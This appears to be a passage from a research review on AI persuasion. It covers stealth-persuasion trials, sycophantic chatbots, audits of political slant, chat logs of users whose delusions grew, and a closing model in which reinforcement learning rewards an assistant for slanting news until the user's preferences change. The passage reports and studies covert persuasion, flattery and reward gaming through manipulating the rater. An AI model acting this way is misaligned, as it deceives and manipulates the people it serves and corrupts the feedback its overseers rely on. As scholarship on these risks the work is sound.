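When an AI argued openly for the same policy, similar people changed their views by much more, 0.36 SD. The small stealth effect is therefore probably not explained by people having already made up their minds about the policy, or by a survey too crude to pick up a change. If the SD was around 25 points on a 100-point scale, 0.36 SD is 9 points, close to the average of 9.4 in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

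The comparison with an unmodified chatbot also controls for regression to the mean, which would have affected both groups equally. But it does not measure any influence that ordinary chatbots have. If the unmodified model leaned slightly to one side, as GPT-4o's summaries of the Seattle strike may have done, both groups were exposed to that lean.

If the three groups were equal in size and everybody finished, each had about 1,050 people, and the difference between two of them would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.09 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might narrow this to about ±0.06 SD. The true effect could therefore be zero or about 0.1 SD. An effect of 0.1 SD would be far smaller than that of the overt conversation, but it would match what Chmel and colleagues found after people had followed progressive video creators for several months. The trial is therefore strong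 evidence against a large effect of this kind of stealth persuasion, but weaker evidence against an effect as big as those of other media.

### How often the topic came up

Kalla's chatbot could make its arguments only when a conversation turned to the policy. Someone who uses an assistant for recipes and work emails may go eight weeks without mentioning tariffs or the minimum wage. If the average effect of 0.034 includes many such people, it understates the effect on those who heard the arguments, much as the gap between towns with and without Fox News understates the effect on viewers. Dividing 0.034 by the share of people who heard any arguments gives the average effect on those people, assuming that the chatbot had no effect on anyone else.

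| Share of users with whom the topic came up (illustrative) | Average effect on those users |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |

The stealth arguments had almost no effect if the topic came up with everyone, but if it came up with only one user in ten, they persuaded the people who heard them about as much as an overt conversation did. The second possibility is plausible because, by the figures CITP cites, most American adults have not used AI for election information, and a single economic policy is a much narrower subject than an election. But questions about jobs, prices or taxes can easily lead to economic policy, and users had eight weeks in which to ask them.

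Which figure matters depends on the question. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, an earlier paper by Kalla's group, distinguishes between whether a message reaches people and whether they accept it. Survey experiments guarantee that the message reaches people by paying them to sit through it. Kalla's average over all users is the figure to use for estimating how much a slanted chatbot would shift the public on one policy, because it accounts for how rarely the topic comes up. But the woman asks about the news every day, so the topic comes up constantly. For her, the effect on people who heard the arguments is the better guide, and it could be anywhere in the range shown in the table.

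### Whether stealth weakened the arguments

An AI's arguments seem to work at least as well on people who don't know it is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with British participants, found that people were persuaded less when they knew a chatbot was trying to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that announcing the AI's aim made its case against a conspiracy theory 1.8 points less effective, with an interval from 6.1 points less to 2.5 points more.

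However, an AI that has to avoid detection can't write as much about the policy. An overt persuader can discuss it for ten minutes, answer each objection and supply two dozen facts, while a covert one has to fit its case into an answer about something else. In *Just the Facts*, halving the length of the AI's replies did not make them detectably less persuasive, but the AI still wrote about 600 words per conversation on the theory the person believed, far more than a passing remark.

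*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* suggests that a chatbot loses some, but far from all, of its influence when it hides its intent. When a shopping chatbot could promote sponsored books however it liked, 61.2% of people chose one. When it also had to hide its intent, fewer people did, but still many more than when the sponsored books were simply placed among the options. Hiding the intent also reduced the share of shoppers who detected the bias from 17.9% to 9.5%. However, these shoppers had come to choose a book, so the chatbot could discuss the sponsored ones at length without seeming to change the subject. Kalla's chatbot had fewer such opportunities, which probably explains more of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 SD than the secrecy does.

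Part of the gap may come from timing. The overt conversation followed the weeks of ordinary use, so people probably answered the survey soon after it. Stealth arguments spread evenly over eight weeks would be four weeks old on average by the end. In *Levers*, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month, and 40% of 0.36 SD is 0.14 SD. If both kinds of argument fade alike, a fairer estimate is that the overt effect was about four times the stealth effect. People in the overt group also knew what the AI wanted them to think, and some may have given the survey answers it wanted.

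Some users may have noticed that the "stealth" chatbot was trying to persuade them. Almost a tenth of the shoppers detected a chatbot's hidden intent during a single purchase, and people who use an assistant for eight weeks have many more chances to do so. A user who notices the assistant arguing for one side may then discount its claims about that policy, or shift her view the other way out of annoyance. A small average effect could therefore include both people who noticed nothing and changed their views slightly and people who noticed and didn't change their views at all. Only asking users what they noticed could separate the two groups.

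### From eight weeks to a year

The table uses the model of accumulation and decay to extend Kalla's estimate to a year of the same treatment. It shows results for three rates of fading, starting from either the estimate itself or 0.1 SD, which is near the top of the rough interval.

| Effect after 8 weeks | After a year if 80% of the shift survives each week | If 95% survives | If nothing fades |
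|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.09 SD | 0.22 SD |
| 0.10 SD | 0.12 SD | 0.28 SD | 0.65 SD |

The results range from a shift too small for most people to care about to nearly twice the shift from the overt conversation. The bottom right corner is unlikely because it combines a high starting estimate with perfect memory. The columns with fading are more plausible, but their figures still differ by up to a factor of seven.

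Three inputs are unknown. The first is how much each conversation shifts a user's views, since the trial reports the total shift after eight weeks but not how many conversations produced it. Averaged over all users, the implied shift is between 0.004 and 0.008 SD a week, less than a fortieth of the effect of one overt conversation. The second is how fast the effects of stealth arguments fade. The available figures come from conversations in which people concentrated on the issue, and they may forget a passing remark sooner. The third is feedback, since a user whose views have shifted a little might ask the assistant about politics more often.

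### How far Kalla's conclusion reaches

Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users to engage with overt persuasion. This point about reach is convincing, since a chatbot that lectured users about economic policy would presumably lose many of them.

The conclusion is less secure for a sender who does more than the trial tested. Kalla's chatbot slanted its answers on only one topic, and only when that topic came up. A company or government that controlled an assistant could slant its answers on jobs, prices, taxes and the record of every minister, and could have it raise these subjects itself. Shifts of 0.034 SD on ten issues would each be small, and Coppock and Green's results suggest that they would not spread to other issues. But they may add up when a voter considers all ten issues at an election.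 A broader slant would also be easier to notice, so the total effect might be smaller than ten such shifts added together.

Everyone in the stealth group heard arguments against their own view, whereas an assistant that favoured the government would challenge some users and agree with others. A trial that uses only opposing arguments can't measure the effects of agreement, such as making people more likely to vote.

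A one-percentage-point shift may also matter more to a country than to any individual. The arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote by less than one point in the towns that received it, and economists have studied that effect for twenty years. Comparing this with Kalla's figure is loose, because Kalla's figure concerns opinion on a policy, and people's choice of candidate is usually harder to change. The comparison also assumes that one slanted assistant reaches a large part of the electorate.

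The lack of a large change in attitudes to one economic policy is weak evidence about core values, as a large change would also have been. The most worrying users may be a small minority who spend hours a day with a chatbot or treat it as a friend. Chmel and colleagues found the largest effects among people who felt most connected to their video creators, and an average over ordinary chatbot users could hide a similar pattern. The deepest changes in the studies of schools and colleges followed years of exposure, so an eight-week experiment can't rule out similar changes from longer AI use.

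### Four weekly arguments with an AI

Repeated conversations about a single subject may not move people much either. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) analysed four weekly sessions in which 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with an AI model. Each person kept the same subject and model throughout. Each session lasted ten exchanges and began with the participant writing at least 50 words about their position. Afterwards, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views, both on a scale up to 100.

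People's conviction in their initial arguments stayed fairly steady. Those who were highly convinced after the first session rarely became much less so, and ratings typically changed by about 10 points from one week to the next. Answers about whether their views had changed varied more, and many were between 60 and 90. Quite a few participants apparently felt that the AI had influenced them, yet kept their original arguments. In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, opinions shifted but most people denied any influence. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that people can recognise the strength of an argument without giving up their position. Some participants may also have reported being influenced out of politeness, as they had just finished the conversation.

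These results are weak evidence that people resist one-sided persuasion, because the AI was not assigned a side. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), which describes the dataset, gives the model's hidden instructions. The model had to point out fallacies in the participant's first message, then keep its replies to about 100 words and never let the participant change the subject. Cards on the screen encouraged participants to challenge the AI in return. Participants could expect criticism of their reasoning whether or not they worried about climate change, but they would not necessarily hear a consistent case for one conclusion.

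The study also had no control group that talked to no AI, or talked to one about something else, so it can't separate the effect of the conversations from ordinary drift in conviction. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the study didn't record any change during it. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and those who kept coming back to a chatbot that found fault with their arguments may have been unusual.

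People who trusted AI more at the outset reported larger changes in their views, as in the conspiracy experiments, where greater trust in AI was associated with larger shifts in belief. But the claim in the paper's title, that AI can persuade only susceptible people, goes well beyond the evidence. The study did not randomly vary how much participants trusted AI, and people who trust it may just be more willing to say that it taught them something.

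### Where people take their problems

Trials of similar length have found changes in whom people want to talk to. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, recruited 1,400 Americans for a three-week experiment and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic AI that agreed with and supported them, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, choosing from prompts about situations where they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. All three AIs used GPT-4o, which tended to flatter people even without instructions to do so, so the researchers added a second step that removed affirming language from the neutral AI's replies.

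| Outcome after use of sycophantic rather than neutral AI | Difference |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 (0.19 SD) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 instead of 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 SD) |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference (0.01 SD) |
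| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference (0.06 SD) |

People who used the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. Among those who used the sycophantic AI, the gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 40% of the loss of social satisfaction, though such an analysis can't prove that it caused the loss. People with the sycophantic AI did not become more arrogant, and they felt no more certain of their views than people with the neutral one.

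Random assignment and a neutral comparison make this one of the better long trials, and about 84% of people in the AI groups completed every session. However, the effects are small, and the result for social satisfaction was exploratory. The evidence on whether effects build up over time is mixed. The shift in where people wanted to seek advice appeared early and persisted without clearly growing, but people felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years.

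Many users would probably choose a sycophantic AI. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they did not rate its advice as more useful.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) collaborated with OpenAI and asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned some people to personal topics, some to non-personal ones and the rest to whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, people said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human. Their preferences moved toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

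Everyone in this trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare kinds of conversation but can't show how a month without AI would have affected people. Participants who could choose their topics also decided how personal to be, and those who confided in the chatbot may already have been starting to like it.

Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments made a cleaner comparison. After a five-minute chat about an emotional experience, 70.1% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect also appeared among people who had initially asked for a human. But the human partner was another participant, so the result doesn't show people would rather confide in a chatbot than in a friend.

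A preference for one confidant over another affects how much the woman uses her assistant, though it is neither a political attitude nor a core value. Someone who starts by asking about the news and ends up discussing her marriage gives the assistant more chances to influence her, and may have fewer conversations with people who would disagree with it. This would be positive feedback in the model of accumulation and decay. Neither trial measured whether people who came to prefer AI for advice also adopted more of its opinions.

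### Four weeks of help with fact-checking

An AI could also make people more dependent on its judgement without arguing for any political position. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to recognise fake news by discussing it with an AI. In three sessions over four weeks, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

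With the AI's help, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. The gain was 22 points in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the third, so there was no sign that people stopped listening as the novelty wore off. This is some of the only evidence on whether later conversations persuade as well as the first, an assumption behind the projections for a year. But each session involved a new claim in which participants had little stake. People may be harder to persuade when they have already heard many arguments for the same policy.

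The participants' accuracy on new items immediately after the AI conversations was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they judged more fake items to be real. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term.

The judgements people made before talking to the AI in each session are a better test of lasting skill. These fell by only 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, with an interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7. Judgements made after the conversations fell more steeply, which Rani and colleagues note could reflect tiredness at the end of a 40-minute session or a brief habit of leaning on the AI. Only 67 of the 105 people recruited remained in the analysis, and no group judged the same items for four weeks without AI. The later items may also have been harder. The trial gives good reason to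 doubt that such conversations teach people to spot fake news, but little reason to think that they cause lasting damage.

How readily people followed the AI may be more relevant to one-sided information. Participants changed their first answer in 81% of conversations where it was wrong and kept it in 99% where it was right. Following the AI served them well because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. Participants therefore never received a wrong answer from the AI, so the trial can't show how many would have accepted one.

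## Observation of AI systems in use

Suppose a chatbot helps convince one user in 10,000 that he is a prophet. A trial with 1,000 participants would have less than a 10% chance of including such a person. Researchers who study chatbots in ordinary use can find these rare cases and follow them through months of conversation. They can also check what chatbots tell people outside persuasion experiments.

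Observation lacks a comparison group, however. The man might have come to believe the same thing after reading about prophecy online, and his chat log can't show whether he would have.

### Slant in chatbots' answers

A chatbot's slant can change within days. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that the Princeton researchers repeated their audit of real ChatGPT accounts about a week after the midterms, with 167 users in the same five states. The users asked, for example, whom they should have voted for if they cared most about the cost of childcare. ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers to such questions, compared with 2 of 576 before the vote, and most of those it named were Democrats. It named candidates equally often with its memory of earlier conversations on and off, so tailoring to the user does not explain the change. ChatGPT may have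 answered differently because the election was over or just because the new questions were in the past tense.

The cited sources also changed. Democracy Works is a non-profit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited it, and none did afterwards.

With memory on, answers after the election still leaned slightly toward the user's own party (0.08 SD, compared with 0.10 SD before it), but this time the result fell just short of statistical significance. Answers to all users leaned much more strongly toward the Democratic side. On a set of news questions, this lean averaged about 0.9 points both before and after the election, on a scale that runs 3 points either way from neutral. This does not prove bias, because two AI models did the rating and might also score an accurate report of bad news for a Republican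 administration as favouring Democrats. But the lean is stable and reaches all users, so exposure to it could accumulate.

Digital Trends reports that in a *Washington Post* test, OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time, while Google's Gemini mostly gave arguments from both sides. The 80% figure probably overstates how one-sided ChatGPT's ordinary answers are. The test used short answers, which leave little room for a second side, while ChatGPT's answers in the Princeton audits averaged more than 600 words.

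Researchers at MIT ran a much larger audit during the 2024 presidential campaign, querying 12 models almost daily for four months and collecting over 16 million responses (MIT CSAIL, *Peering inside political AI*). Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that every future American election should have such a study. The Princeton results support her view, since an audit that stopped on election day would have missed the recommendations that followed.

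### Slant in edited and explained posts

AI can also slant what people write to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Oxford Internet Institute, tested nine AI models on posts that people had written about contested topics. The researchers asked the models to improve the posts while preserving their voice and meaning, similar to a feature that LinkedIn offered for more than two years before withdrawing it in 2026. Software then rated the original and improved versions on a scale from "against" to "in favour".

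The models moved posts in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3 moved them toward "in favour" on every topic in the main dataset except atheism, and models from other companies mostly did the same. Merely making each post more emphatic would have moved supporters' and opponents' posts apart and left the average about where it was. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Tools That Can Steer Public Opinion Fall Outside Current Regulation* lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that gained, and the death penalty among those that lost.

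Asking a model for its opinion does not reliably reveal this kind of slant. Models' stated opinions on a topic correlated only moderately (0.41) with the direction in which they shifted posts. For example, models expressed a favourable view of atheism but made people's posts about it less favourable.

In a separate audit, Tsirtsis and colleagues used instructions published by X to recreate "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the AI model Grok adds three sentences of context to a post. They had Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion five times each, and another AI model judged which side each of the 1,170 sentences supported. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the sentences supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most sentences supported the position and 4% opposed it. In a statistical model that accounted for repeated explanations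 of the same post, Grok's sentences were 24 percentage points more likely to support the post's position when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice (95% interval 9 to 38).

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. One guideline, an instruction to offer "truthful and based insights" and challenge mainstream narratives, accounted for about 20 of the 24 points. Without it, the remaining imbalance was not statistically significant. A general instruction about mainstream narratives therefore produced a slant on abortion, perhaps without anyone at X intending it. The audit shows that a platform can change the slant of its AI by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. The posts dated from 2016 and covered only one topic, so the audit does not show how Grok treats other subjects.

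### A simulation of how slant might spread

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what would happen if AI edited posts throughout a social network. In their model, each person repeatedly updates her opinion:

new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion in the posts she reads

Here s is her stubbornness, from 0 to 1. The AI pulls each post part of the way toward its own position before anyone reads it. Readers' opinions shift a little, their next posts reflect the shift, and the AI pulls those posts further.

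Let k be the share of the distance to its own position that the AI closes with each edit. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is mutual, the average opinion in the network eventually shifts by this multiple of the effect of a single edit:

(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s) × k)

Suppose opinion averages 50 on a 100-point scale, the AI's position is 80, and each edit closes a tenth of the gap. One round of editing then moves the average post by 3 points.

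| Stubbornness (s) | Eventual shift in average opinion |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.9 points |
| 0.3 | 5.7 points |
| 0.1 | 14.2 points |

The researchers also ran simulations on the real follower links among about 80,000 Twitter accounts, with AI editing the posts of 60% of users. The eventual shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one round of editing. But they drew each user's opinion and stubbornness at random, and they assumed that the same users always post the AI's version and that readers take it for the writer's own view. So although the audit is evidence that models slant posts, the simulation shows only that such a slant could grow. The researchers call for a large study of real users.

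### Anthropic's count of distorted beliefs and judgements

Chat logs show how users respond to an AI, while audits of answers cover only what the AI says. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion, and for conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. They also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

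| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement untrue to their own values | None found |

These are shares of conversations, not of people. At the average rate, someone who starts three conversations a day would have almost one a year with severe potential to distort beliefs, but a small group of users probably has most of these conversations. The rate also varies by subject. Moderate or severe potential for any of these harms appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture, but in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40%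 of use.

Rates this low are sensitive to classification errors. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, and a classifier that wrongly flagged just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 would account for about 750 of them. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The classifier probably also misses some cases, because someone who acts on a false belief may never mention it to the chatbot.

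The last row of the table is this study's closest measure of core values, but it provides very little evidence about them. The researchers could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had changed gradually would be unlikely to do either.

Users' ratings provide some evidence on whether they notice distortion. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief, but conversations in which users had acted against their values got a thumbs-up less often than average. Users who regretted their actions had noticed that something was wrong, and often complained that a message they had sent did not sound like them. Most users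 who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended.

Potential for distortion became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. This may reflect changes in the models or in how people use them. It may also reflect a change in who sends ratings, because fewer people have simple mistakes to complain about as chatbots improve.

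### How a user's own view becomes the one-sided source

In the Claude conversations, the chatbot distorted beliefs more often by agreeing too readily with what the user already thought than by inventing facts, which was rare. The user sought confirmation, got it, and built a further claim on it. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. If a woman describes a quarrel with her husband and asks whether he is a narcissist, the chatbot has only her account, so its verdict repeats that account and makes it seem more authoritative.

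Her mistake would be to count the chatbot's agreement as independent evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 0.11) that a colleague is plotting against her. If she treats each confirmation as weak evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, five confirmations raise her belief to about 46% and ten raise it to 87%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence, so the correct ratio is 1 and she should stay at 10%. This is the same double-counting as in persuasion bias, except that the original report was her own.

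*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics, either by debating it with a chatbot that took a position or by reading a fixed statement. People's opinions hardly changed, but the chatbot's answers moved substantially toward the user's opinion. Both users and the chatbot moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the user, and changes of position were most likely after the user told a personal story.

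A survey before and after such a debate would find almost no persuasion. Yet the chatbot would have moved from opposing the user toward agreeing with her, and she might well take that as a sign that she was right. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, described a similar risk for voters in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), saying that they may leave a conversation more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world".

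### Users whose delusions grew over long chats

The most extreme changes of belief in the literature on chatbots come from people who developed delusions during long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 such users, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The median conversation had about 14 messages, but the mean was 82, so a few must have been extremely long.

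About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One tried to found a church and wrote as a prophet. Another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

| Content of messages | Share |
|---|---|
| User expresses delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
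| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot credits the user or their ideas with grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot shows some form of sycophancy | More than 70% of chatbot messages |

The last figure is less worrying than it sounds, because the researchers counted summaries of what the user had just written as sycophancy, and many harmless conversations contain them. An AI model labelled the messages and agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

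These percentages don't measure how common delusions are among chatbot users. The 19 people came forward, many of them through a support group, because they or their families believed a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. People who still believed in their discoveries had little reason to volunteer. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, but a count of patients under psychiatric care doesn't give a rate for users in general either.

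The logs also cannot show that the chatbots caused the delusions. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, and someone who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot for longer. For example, conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but this could be because the chatbot's affection kept people talking or because people who were already attached talked more. Equally long logs from users who stayed well would help separate these explanations.

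It is still reasonable to think that the chatbots played some causal role. They repeatedly endorsed the delusions and sometimes dismissed evidence against them, when a friend would probably have expressed doubt. Sharma and colleagues found the same cycle of confirmation and escalation in Claude conversations that they had not selected for reported harm. Some of these users also came to see themselves as prophets or targets of surveillance, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. One-sided exposure to an AI can therefore accompany very deep changes in belief, but in these cases the AI usually supports the user's own view.

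### Campaigns and foreign influence operations

In the 2026 midterms, some campaigns used AI to argue with voters by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm, Vector Political, sent more than 3 million texts, which led to about 35,000 conversations. Ace Parsi's congressional campaign in West Virginia sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, talked with the chatbot. Vector says 10% to 20% of those who reply stay for at least an hour.

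In Canada, a conversation with the pro-Carney AI raised the share of people intending to vote for him by 5 percentage points. If Parsi's chatbot had been as effective, 400 conversations would have gained him about 20 votes. Because few people responded, that is less than one vote for every 1,000 texts. The true number could be lower, since people who answer a candidate's texts may already support him.

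Campaigns have also begun trying to influence the answers of ordinary chatbots. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a transit board race near Denver that chatbots did not recognise. One candidate got profiles for himself and his opponents on the election site Ballotpedia so that the site would list the race. This helped voters, but a less scrupulous campaign could use the same method to promote only its own side. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT cited Ballotpedia in 38% of its answers before the election.

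Candidates can gain an advantage just by publishing more. NPR reports that when a voter in West Virginia asked ChatGPT about immigration, it gave details of the sitting senator's record but said it had found less material on the senator's opponent. Voters might not notice such an imbalance if the chatbot did not mention it.

Foreign governments mostly struggled to find an audience for their influence operations. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* summarises several investigations of these operations, which increasingly use AI. Three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian operation produced more than 150,000 posts on X, and over 1,000 automated accounts boosted them. An Iranian operation published about 100 articles under invented names, most of them about relations between Iran and the United States.

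American campaigns had much more reach. By the last weekend before the vote, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly from Republicans, backed by more than $187 million. The Democrats then won by a wide margin, in line with many earlier polls. Abdul El-Sayed and James Talarico both won after being mocked in prominent AI-generated videos.

This makes a large effect on the results unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Nobody knows how the same election would have gone without the advertisements, and a shift of one percentage point would be hard to detect in a landslide.

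### Whether attention is the bottleneck

Simon argues that persuasiveness is the easy part of influence, while getting someone's attention and then changing a settled view are much harder. Astral Codex Ten's *Mostly Skeptical Thoughts On The Chatbot Propaganda Apocalypse* similarly argues that one prolific author already produces more arguments against COVID vaccines than most people will ever read, so a million chatbots writing more would change little. Which arguments people see depends on media coverage and their own habits, not on how many exist.

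Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because campaigns still have to pay to reach people, even though AI makes the conversation almost free. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes AI as persuasive under controlled conditions but considers its real-world impact uncertain.

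The argument applies well to outsiders, such as Parsi's campaign or the operators of fake accounts on X, but less well to whoever controls an assistant that people already use. About half of American adults say they use chatbots, according to Pew figures that NPR cites. The West Virginian voter, who also uses ChatGPT to plan meals and look for work, spent hours discussing his ballot with it. In the Princeton audits, ChatGPT reported that 41% of participants had discussed politics, elections or government with it before the midterms, and 50% afterwards. Participants had volunteered for a study of election answers, so the shares may be lower among users in general.

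Astral Codex Ten describes a version of this scenario in which many of a person's trusted online friends are secretly bots. Most of what they post is good, and they only occasionally mention a relative who supposedly died after a vaccination. An assistant that is useful every day would also have the person's trust, without having to pretend to be human.

Daily attention may not be enough to change attitudes, though. Kalla's stealth chatbot had users' daily attention for eight weeks but changed their attitudes very little, possibly because the policy seldom came up. Simon's second obstacle, that settled views are hard to change, also remains. The reply to the attention argument is therefore strongest for subjects that people raise often but have no firm opinion about, such as candidates for minor offices.

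A slow effect would also be hard to detect. Suppose half of all voters use assistants with the same political lean, and after two years this has moved 1% of those users from one party to the other. The favored party's share of the vote would rise by half a percentage point, but a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. Economists detected an effect of about this size from Fox News only because the channel reached some towns years before others. A chatbot update usually reaches users everywhere at about the same time, so researchers can't compare towns in this way. People who avoid chatbots are a poor comparison group because they differ from users in too many other ways.

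Outsiders also can't see what the assistant tells people. Journalists and opponents can object to a misleading political advertisement because it is public, but only the user sees a conversation with a chatbot, as Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out. Volunteers can share their conversations, as they did with the researchers at Princeton and with Moore and colleagues, but they may not be typical users. The company that runs the assistant could give a randomly chosen half of its users a less slanted version and survey both halves a year later. Outsiders couldn't run this experiment without the company's help.

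## Whether training rewards changing the user, and what limits are proposed

The woman's assistant could come to slant her news even if nobody at the company cares how she votes. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system writes replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score reflects users' approval over weeks, it can rise because the assistant serves people better or because people become easier to please. For example, if the woman has come to enjoy good news about the governing party, the assistant can easily please her every morning. The score doesn't distinguish the two causes, so training could strengthen whatever behaviour changed her tastes.

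### When the AI can change the person who rates it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this possibility into mathematics. In the usual model of reinforcement learning, the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function R scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions and anything else that affects how she judges what the AI does. The model then has two rules:

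next s and next θ depend on the current s, the current θ and the action a

score for the step = R_θ(s, a, next s)

A person can therefore score the same action differently at different times, and the AI's actions help determine what she believes and values when she gives the next score.

Suppose the woman is either an even-handed reader, who wants both sides, or a partisan one, who wants good news about her party. Each morning, the assistant sends her a balanced or a slanted briefing. By the next morning, a slanted briefing makes her partisan and a balanced one makes her even-handed. Real people change far more slowly, but this assumption simplifies the arithmetic. She rates each briefing out of 10.

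| Rating (invented) | Balanced briefing | Slanted briefing |
|---|---|---|
| When she is even-handed | 6 | 2 |
| When she is partisan | 3 | 9 |

She gives balanced briefings 6 points every day, and slanted ones 2 on the first day and 9 on each day after that. Balanced briefings earn more over two days (12 points to 11), but slanted ones earn more over three days (20 to 18) and over a week (56 to 42). An AI trained to maximise her total rating for the week would do best by slanting the news from the first morning, even though she starts the week even-handed and dislikes slanted news.

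Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He scores the first conspiracy video at −100 and each later one at +100, so the total score is positive from the third step.

### Initial, current or final preferences

The result depends on whose ratings count.

| Total for the week, judged by... | Balanced all week | Slanted all week |
|---|---|---|
| Her preferences each day | 42 | 56 |
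| Her initial preferences | 42 | 14 |
| Her final preferences | 42 | 63 |

Her final preferences favour slant most strongly, because by then she has become a partisan reader and also approves of the first morning's briefing. Slant would win 9 to 6 by this standard even after a single day.

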